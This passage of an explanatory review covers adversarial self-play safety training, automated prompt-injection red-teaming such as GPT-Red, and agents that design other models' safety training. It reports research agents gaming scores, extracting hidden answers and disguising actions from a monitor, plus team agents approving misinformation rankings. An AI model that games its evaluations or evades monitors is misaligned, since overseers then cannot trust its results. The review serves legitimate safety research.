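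The programming teams had reviewers, but the reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the code. In one news project, an agent proposed a ranking that promoted misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. In another, one agent promised in a document to limit misinformation, while a different agent's code ranked misinformation first. Misleading articles made up 88% of that team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. This looks more like poor coordination than willingness to do harm, but readers would get the misleading articles either way.

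Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting teams that varied in size (from 3 to 16 agents), roles and lines of communication, and the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these.

RedDebate and the team experiments had opposite results, possibly because their setups differed. In RedDebate, the models had no business goal, all of them saw every answer, and a judge checked every answer. In the teams, a member could avoid an objection by leaving the objector off the next email. A laptop agent's question about backups can protect the research data only if the agent about to delete the data receives the question and has to answer it.

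## Practice against an opponent

Training against an opponent gives two models opposite goals, whereas the agents in a debate all work towards a good answer. The attacker gets a reward for provoking unsafe behaviour, and the defender gets one for resisting, usually while also doing its task.

Developers already train models on fixed collections of attacks, but a model can learn to resist everything in the collection and still fail against something new. An attacker that keeps learning can search for the weaknesses that remain. A typical round of training has four steps:

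1. The attacker receives a goal and writes a message.
2. The defender answers the message, or meets it while working on a task.
3. A program or an automatic judge checks the result and gives each side its reward.
4. Training makes the better-rewarded outputs of each side more likely.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the request to make a wrong response more likely, but it must keep a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, it can reason privately before it writes.

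A separate judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. These labels set the defender's reward, where h and r are fixed amounts:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +h + r |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +h − r |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | +h + r |
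| Harmless | Refusal | +h − r |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, which makes this a zero-sum game. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing. Small extra rewards outside the zero-sum game encourage the right format and discourage the attacker from changing the purpose of the request.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The attacker chooses a prompt a, the defender chooses an answer d, and the reward r(a, d) is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. The attacker tries to make the average reward low and the defender tries to make it high:

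min over π_A, max over π_D of E[r(a, d)]

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to whatever the attacker sends.

The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt q got an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send q every time and hold the defender to −1. An attacker at equilibrium is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's average would have to be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

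This argument assumes that a refusal always counts as safe and never earns less than 0. It also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models' answers are usually generated partly at random. For such models, the argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt isn't negative. It doesn't rule out a defender that gives a good answer worth +1 nine times out of ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 one time in ten, because the average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

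Real training falls short of the theorem in other ways. Liu and colleagues point out that it describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one. Their own training stopped after 200 steps. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so the defender isn't penalized for a harmful answer that the judge misses. The extra rewards narrow the guarantee further, because the researchers interpret them as limits on which strategies the players may use, and a real attacker doesn't have to respect those limits.

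The defender learned to give harmless answers to its own attacker almost every time, but after training, Qwen2.5-14B still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

### Safety and general ability after self-play

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model. The first two columns of figures show attack success rates on disguised harmful requests. The third shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and the last shows its general helpfulness score.

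| Training | WildJailbreak (%) | HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed requests, plus ordinary examples | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone made the model safest but cut its helpfulness score by over 40%. The researchers restored the score by adding ordinary requests, paired with the original model's answers, to the training, but this made the model somewhat less safe.

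Self-play also beat training on fixed requests, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The fixed set seems to have contained only plain requests, so part of the advantage could come from practising on disguised requests rather than from facing an attacker that adapts. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, self-play did better on WildJailbreak (48.9% compared with 56.6%, where lower is better) but no better on HarmBench (16.1% compared with 15.9%).

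The stronger evidence for training both sides is that it makes the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained both through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied by a measure of similarity in meaning. An attacker can keep repeating a successful tactic until the defender learns to resist it, which a fixed defender never does.

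Scores on tests of knowledge and science hardly changed, but the model's score for following precise instructions, such as length limits, fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Training on fixed requests lowered this score about as much, so the opponent probably wasn't the cause. Self-play without private reasoning lowered it by only half a point. But private reasoning helped Llama-3.1-8B avoid over-refusal. After self-play without the ordinary examples, that model answered 85.2% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests if it could reason first and 52.8% if it couldn't.

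The model practiced on single messages, and this helped less against attacks that ran over several turns. A multi-turn attacking system achieved 66% of its goals against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 76% before training. The test had only 50 goals, so the difference is five goals.

### One attacker and many defenders

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, applied this kind of training to agents at a much larger scale. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that looks for prompt injections effective against other agents. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

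Each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as web research, and a defender chosen from a group. The software picks one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a harmful goal. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It gets no reward if that version breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task from the point where it encounters the planted material.

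The attacker gets a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender gets a reward only if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task, so it can't earn one by refusing to work.

Wallace and colleagues first tried a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, since it only had to find something that worked on one opponent. When the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker has to identify each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt. Attackers trained without a learning defender did well against the model they had practised on and worse against unfamiliar ones.

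The researchers also compared defenders that had practised against different attackers. Two were frozen models that followed written instructions, and one of these could try its drafts on the defender first. The third learned through self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. This shows that training the attacker helps, but not whether the two sides have to learn at the same time, because neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack.

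OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks that GPT-Red had generated and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In a separate exercise where GPT-Red could generate new attacks against each model, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. The model also resisted every attack in a human-written collection, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

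Earlier models did worse, but they differed from GPT-5.6 in more than this training, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. A low success rate per attempt can also leave a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and the exercise left out the other protections around a deployed model. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

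Other groups are developing similar training for agents that use tools. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together over several turns, then trains the defender on demonstrations that were both safe and successful. *CoDeL* (2026) includes cases with no attack, and the judge in *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) labels each run for safety and task success. All three methods are meant to stop the defender from avoiding attacks by abandoning the user's task.

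### Keeping the two sides balanced

A model learns little from a game it always wins. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when two untrained models began training together, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so the defender learns almost nothing from a group of attacks that all fail.

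AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone before the defender starts to learn. The two separate models then take turns learning, each for ten steps while the other is frozen. To prevent over-refusal, each batch for the defender mixes attacks with harmless requests. The defender gets a higher reward the less its answer to an attack serves the harmful goal, and the more helpful its answer to a harmless request is. The method standardises each kind of reward separately so that no one kind can dominate.

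The table compares defenders built on Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is a 2025 method that also trains two separate models, and DAN is a set of well-known attacks. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that each defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | XSTest, harmless (%) | WildJailbreak, harmless (%) |
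|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

Training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer, but the defender also refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. AdvGame resisted more attacks than AdvGRPO on two of the three tests and refused more harmless requests on XSTest. The comparison with Self-RedTeam is less reliable because the figures come from AdvGame's developers, who reported that Self-RedTeam answered 82.8% of the harmless XSTest requests. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, reported 96.0% for their own Qwen2.5-7B defender. AdvGRPO's defenders kept almost all of their general knowledge and reasoning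 ability.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times. The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's head start, and to 30.4% without separate standardisation. Results varied so much between runs that the size of these effects is uncertain. Every version still answered about 96% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Every version also kept the harmless requests in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed.

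AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, even with two techniques for keeping its wording varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why the defender still failed against about a quarter of the DAN attacks. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or, as in GPT-Red, using a range of defenders.

### Teams under attack

An attacker that gets one agent in a team to misbehave may reach the others through that agent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-MARL*, trained teams of three agents that solve a problem in sequence. The attacker was software that varied a pool of attacks and kept the ones that worked, not a trained model. The team earned 1 point for a safe final answer and another 0.5 for a correct one, with penalties for unsafe or incorrect answers.

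After training, a team of 1.5-billion-parameter models had an attack success rate of 48% on HarmBench, down from 69%, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 43% to 48%. The mathematics test had only 100 problems, so the team solved just five more than before. An untrained team of 7-billion-parameter models did better on both measures, with 36% attack success and 65% accuracy in mathematics.

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the evolving pool with attackers that learn. The attackers are first trained on about 4,000 examples, for the same reason that AdvGRPO gives its attacker a head start. Each defender is rewarded for safety and for doing the task, based on both its own response and the team's final output. Safety counts twice as much as the task in the first half of training and half as much in the second half.

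In training, each agent's score is its reward minus the average for its side. If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, the average is 0.5, so their scores are +1, +1 and −2. Without this shared average, training was less stable and the defenders' replies became about 13% shorter near the end, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution.

The table shows how often a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents produced a harmful final output on programming tasks when an attacker had altered the user's instructions.

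| How the team communicates | No defence (%) | Each agent checks its input (%) | Separate guard agent (%) | AdvEvo-MARL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 22.29 | 14.29 | 8.00 | 6.86 |
| Two agents report to a third | 29.14 | 21.71 | 10.29 | 5.14 |
| Everyone with everyone | 34.86 | 29.71 | 17.86 | 14.86 |

AdvEvo-MARL usually did best in the other tests too, though the guard agent sometimes matched or beat it. But agents can behave unsafely even when the team's final output is safe. In the fully connected teams, 40.48% of agents still behaved unsafely at some point, about the same as with a guard agent. A team that only writes text can correct this before it answers, but a team that deletes files may not be able to undo the damage.

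Pan and colleagues claim that the training preserved task performance and sometimes improved it. The 7-billion-parameter teams improved on all three tests, by up to 3.67 points, but the 3-billion-parameter teams lost up to 3 points. The defenders had also practised on 4,000 mathematics problems, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers partly addressed this by training other teams against a fixed set of attacks. Teams trained against attackers that learned scored up to 4 points higher on the tasks than those teams. The attack success rate against them was also about 12 points lower when one team member turned malicious, but their advantage was small against the other two kinds of attack.

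### Harm without an attacker

The defenders in these studies practised resisting attacks and became better at it, including against some unfamiliar attacks. The accident on the laptop had no attacker, and a reward like GPT-Red's would penalise the deletion only if the check on the user's task looked at more than free disk space.

Resisting attacks and avoiding accidents can be separate abilities. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks in one exercise. But in the experiment with self-edited programs described earlier, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's versions became unsafe without anyone attacking them.

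Training could in principle reward an opponent for causing accidents, as with the opponent imagined earlier that hides irreplaceable files in clean-up jobs. Self-RedTeam, GPT-Red, AdvGRPO and AdvEvo-MARL did not reward their attackers for this. The judge would have to compare everything on the laptop before and after the task, because neither the request nor the defender's reply would look harmful. The training would also need clean-up jobs in which every folder had a backup, or the defender could win by asking permission for every deletion.

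## Agents that design another model's safety training

People designed the training in Constitutional AI, where a model wrote the comments, and in self-play, where a model wrote the attacks. In three Anthropic studies from 2026, agents did much of this design work. The agent proposes a way to change another model's behaviour, runs the training, measures the result and tries again. Its own weights stay the same, and it learns by keeping notes on what has worked.

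### Writing test cases for a known failure

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) starts from one example of bad behaviour, such as a model dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees. An agent guesses which features of the request caused the failure. For each guess, it gets 20 requests that should trigger the same failure and 20 similar ones where the normal response is fine. It sees how often the target model fails on these requests and uses the failure rates to make better guesses. After ten rounds, it has 50 to 60 guesses and over 1,000 requests of each kind.

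The system keeps about a tenth of the guesses out of training, usually the most unusual ones, to test whether the fix generalises. A second agent then trains the target model on the rest, mixed with ordinary examples so that the model doesn't forget other skills. The agent makes 30 attempts, adjusting the mixture and the training settings after each one. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, and as little over-caution as possible.

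Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B for three failures: sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request. On test cases that A3 wrote, they report fewer failures than the original model for all three, and better results than training on a random mixture of the same data. On unfamiliar sycophancy cases, the trained model failed 5.3% of the time and was wrongly stubborn 1.1% of the time. For jailbreaks, a simpler method that generated many requests at once and kept the hardest tenth still left a failure rate of 12.7% on unfamiliar cases.

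A3's model also did better on these cases than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but the comparison favours it because only A3's model had trained on cases from the same generator. Outside benchmarks are a fairer test. On one, the sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and on another, political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores for knowledge and science hardly changed. These are real gains, but the 42.0% sycophancy rate is still far above the 5.3% on the agent's own test cases. The two tests define sycophancy differently, and the agent's cases probably covered only part of the problem. The jailbreak fix was not tested on an outside benchmark.

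The method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B. With the settings that worked for Qwen, Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data ordinary examples, but that left only a small share for examples meant to reduce sycophancy, which fell by only a little over two points.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study took on a more open question: how can a weak model supervise a stronger one? The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The weak teacher labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong student learns from the labels. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

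PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If w is 60% and c is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Each had its own workspace, access to a shared forum, and a remote service that scored its attempts. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. In the invented example, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

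The agents' methods were mostly understandable. One method that recovered 68% trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers.

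The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They began with the researchers' own code for the earlier methods and worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They could also submit an unlimited number of attempts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the study, that this in effect made the test set part of the search, so the 97% is probably too high.

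The agents also tried to game the score. Some found shortcuts that bypassed the weak teacher, some kept lucky runs, and some used the scoring service to work out hidden answers. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low.

Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about double the human result for coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Anthropic's page calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap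 and describe another that had recovered 93%. The researchers may therefore never have tried the best method at that scale.

This study measured accuracy at judging replies, not whether any model became safer.

### A search loop for ten failures

The August study returned to safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten failures, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed published methods for each failure. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

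1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any result, so it can't change the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a larger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
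5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posts the result for all five agents.

Each benchmark is scored by how much of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect score the training closes. Improving from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower total when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the total is zero.

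The table gives the best result Chen and colleagues reported for each failure, and the size of the larger model on which they later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96 | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82 | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it reads | 79 | 2× |
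| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67 | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60 | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57 | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for advantage | 41 | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 | 2× |
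| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | 2× |

The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's pages also give a figure of 4.5, which, as the last column shows, is for deception alone. In each case the researchers ran the method again on the larger model instead of transferring the trained weights.

Most of the methods the agents proposed were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers from when it wasn't giving in to the user. In a separate test, agents that could use only ordinary training on examples closed at most 6.0% of the sycophancy gap, even when they could create any data they liked. Adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the training method seems to have mattered more than the data.

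### What the capability checks could miss

To catch fixes that made a model less useful, the scoring program also ran three capability tests: 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It rejected a method only if, on any test, the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's.

The check uses so few questions that, by Chen and colleagues' estimate, a score could drop by about 11 to 13 points before the check would detect it. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, and the methods for five of the failures lowered that score by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

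*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, says that the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities. Anthropic's summary says that they worked without degrading capabilities, which is too strong. Even the weaker claim depends on what the tests covered, and the main tests didn't include coding or long tasks with tools.

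### Withheld benchmarks and conversations with an auditor

Agents that try 150 methods against the same benchmarks will find some that work only on those benchmarks. The researchers therefore kept one more benchmark for each failure in files that the agents couldn't open. The one for prompt injection tested agents using tools, a setting the search didn't include. The model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. Some of these were closer to the originals than others, and the one for power seeking was the same text-adventure benchmark with different games.

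Using several benchmarks in the search seems to have been essential. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and the model got worse on a third (−11.9%). A larger experiment with jailbreaks had much the same result. Training on one benchmark also rewarded refusing everything, and some of the methods that the over-refusal check rejected left models answering only 6% of harmless requests.

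The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. A person writes a short description of the behaviour to look for, and an auditor model invents a situation that might provoke it and talks to the target model for several turns. A judge model then scores the worst thing the target did, from 1 (safe) to 10. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal gets 1 and detailed harmful help gets 8 or more. Because the auditor invents new situations, a model can't pass by learning the format of a benchmark.

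In audits of one, three and five turns, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure. But the size of the improvement varied more than it had on the benchmarks, where the agents had closed about four-fifths of the gap for both prompt injection and deception. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. For deception, a method from the middle of the rankings did as well in the audit as the winner, so the later part of the search may have improved the benchmark scores without making the model more honest.

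In the Petri evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and another Claude model had designed the training. If Claude models share a blind spot, both models could miss the same problem.

### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. These researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked in parallel, so this took about 32 agent-hours and cost roughly $130 in model fees at the reported $4 per agent-hour, excluding the cost of training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

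The agents had a large advantage because they could see their results. They made about 150 attempts and counted the best, while the human researchers submitted a plan and could not adjust it. Scoring by geometric mean added to the humans' disadvantage, because a plan scored zero if there was a single benchmark it didn't improve. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

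Anthropic's summary reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the deception gap over several runs, while the human average was 20%. The human figure covers all the proposals, not just the best ones. The summary puts the agents' lead at 20% when it compares the best from each group.

The researchers also gave agents a human proposal as a starting point in 30 runs. These runs did about as well as 30 runs without one. For problems with a clear score, the agents don't seem to need a person to choose the direction, although they had all read a survey of human research first.

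As in April, some agents cheated. A check of 1,601 methods found 39 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks or disguised what they were doing from the monitor. None of these cases became a reported method. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their plans. Chen and colleagues warn that it might not catch a model that tried harder to avoid detection.

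### A weaker model training a stronger one

In another experiment, the agent was Claude Sonnet 5 and the target was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, closed 72%.

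This result has the most obvious practical importance, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the small models. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the 65% partly measures how well the agent learned to satisfy that audit. The early model had also already received some safety training. The small dataset doesn't replace Anthropic's full training, which has to deal with many problems besides these ten.

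### Limits and outside criticism

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ten failures are narrow and that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. An agent can't search for a fix to a failure that nobody can measure. None of the ten failures involves an agent destroying irreplaceable files while trying to help, as in the laptop example.

They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because developers often keep training a model after correcting its behaviour, and Hahm and colleagues found that training agents even on harmless web and coding tasks can make them less safe.

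The most detailed criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could produce convincing but wrong conclusions even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more advanced model. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Results from similar models may also share errors, so ten studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

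Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide which method wins. That answers the objection to automating the search, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing and whether a good score justifies releasing a model. Bowkis and colleagues worry about these judgements. The audits of deception show how much they can matter, because a method that looked like a near-complete fix on one measure was a modest improvement on another.

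Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but did not repeat the experiments. As of October 2026, no one outside Anthropic was known to have repeated any of the three studies. Anthropic has released the code for all three, and the August methods each need only about half an hour on a single processor, so other groups could check the smaller experiments quickly. The Opus 4.8 result is harder to check because it depends on an early version of the model that Anthropic hasn't released.
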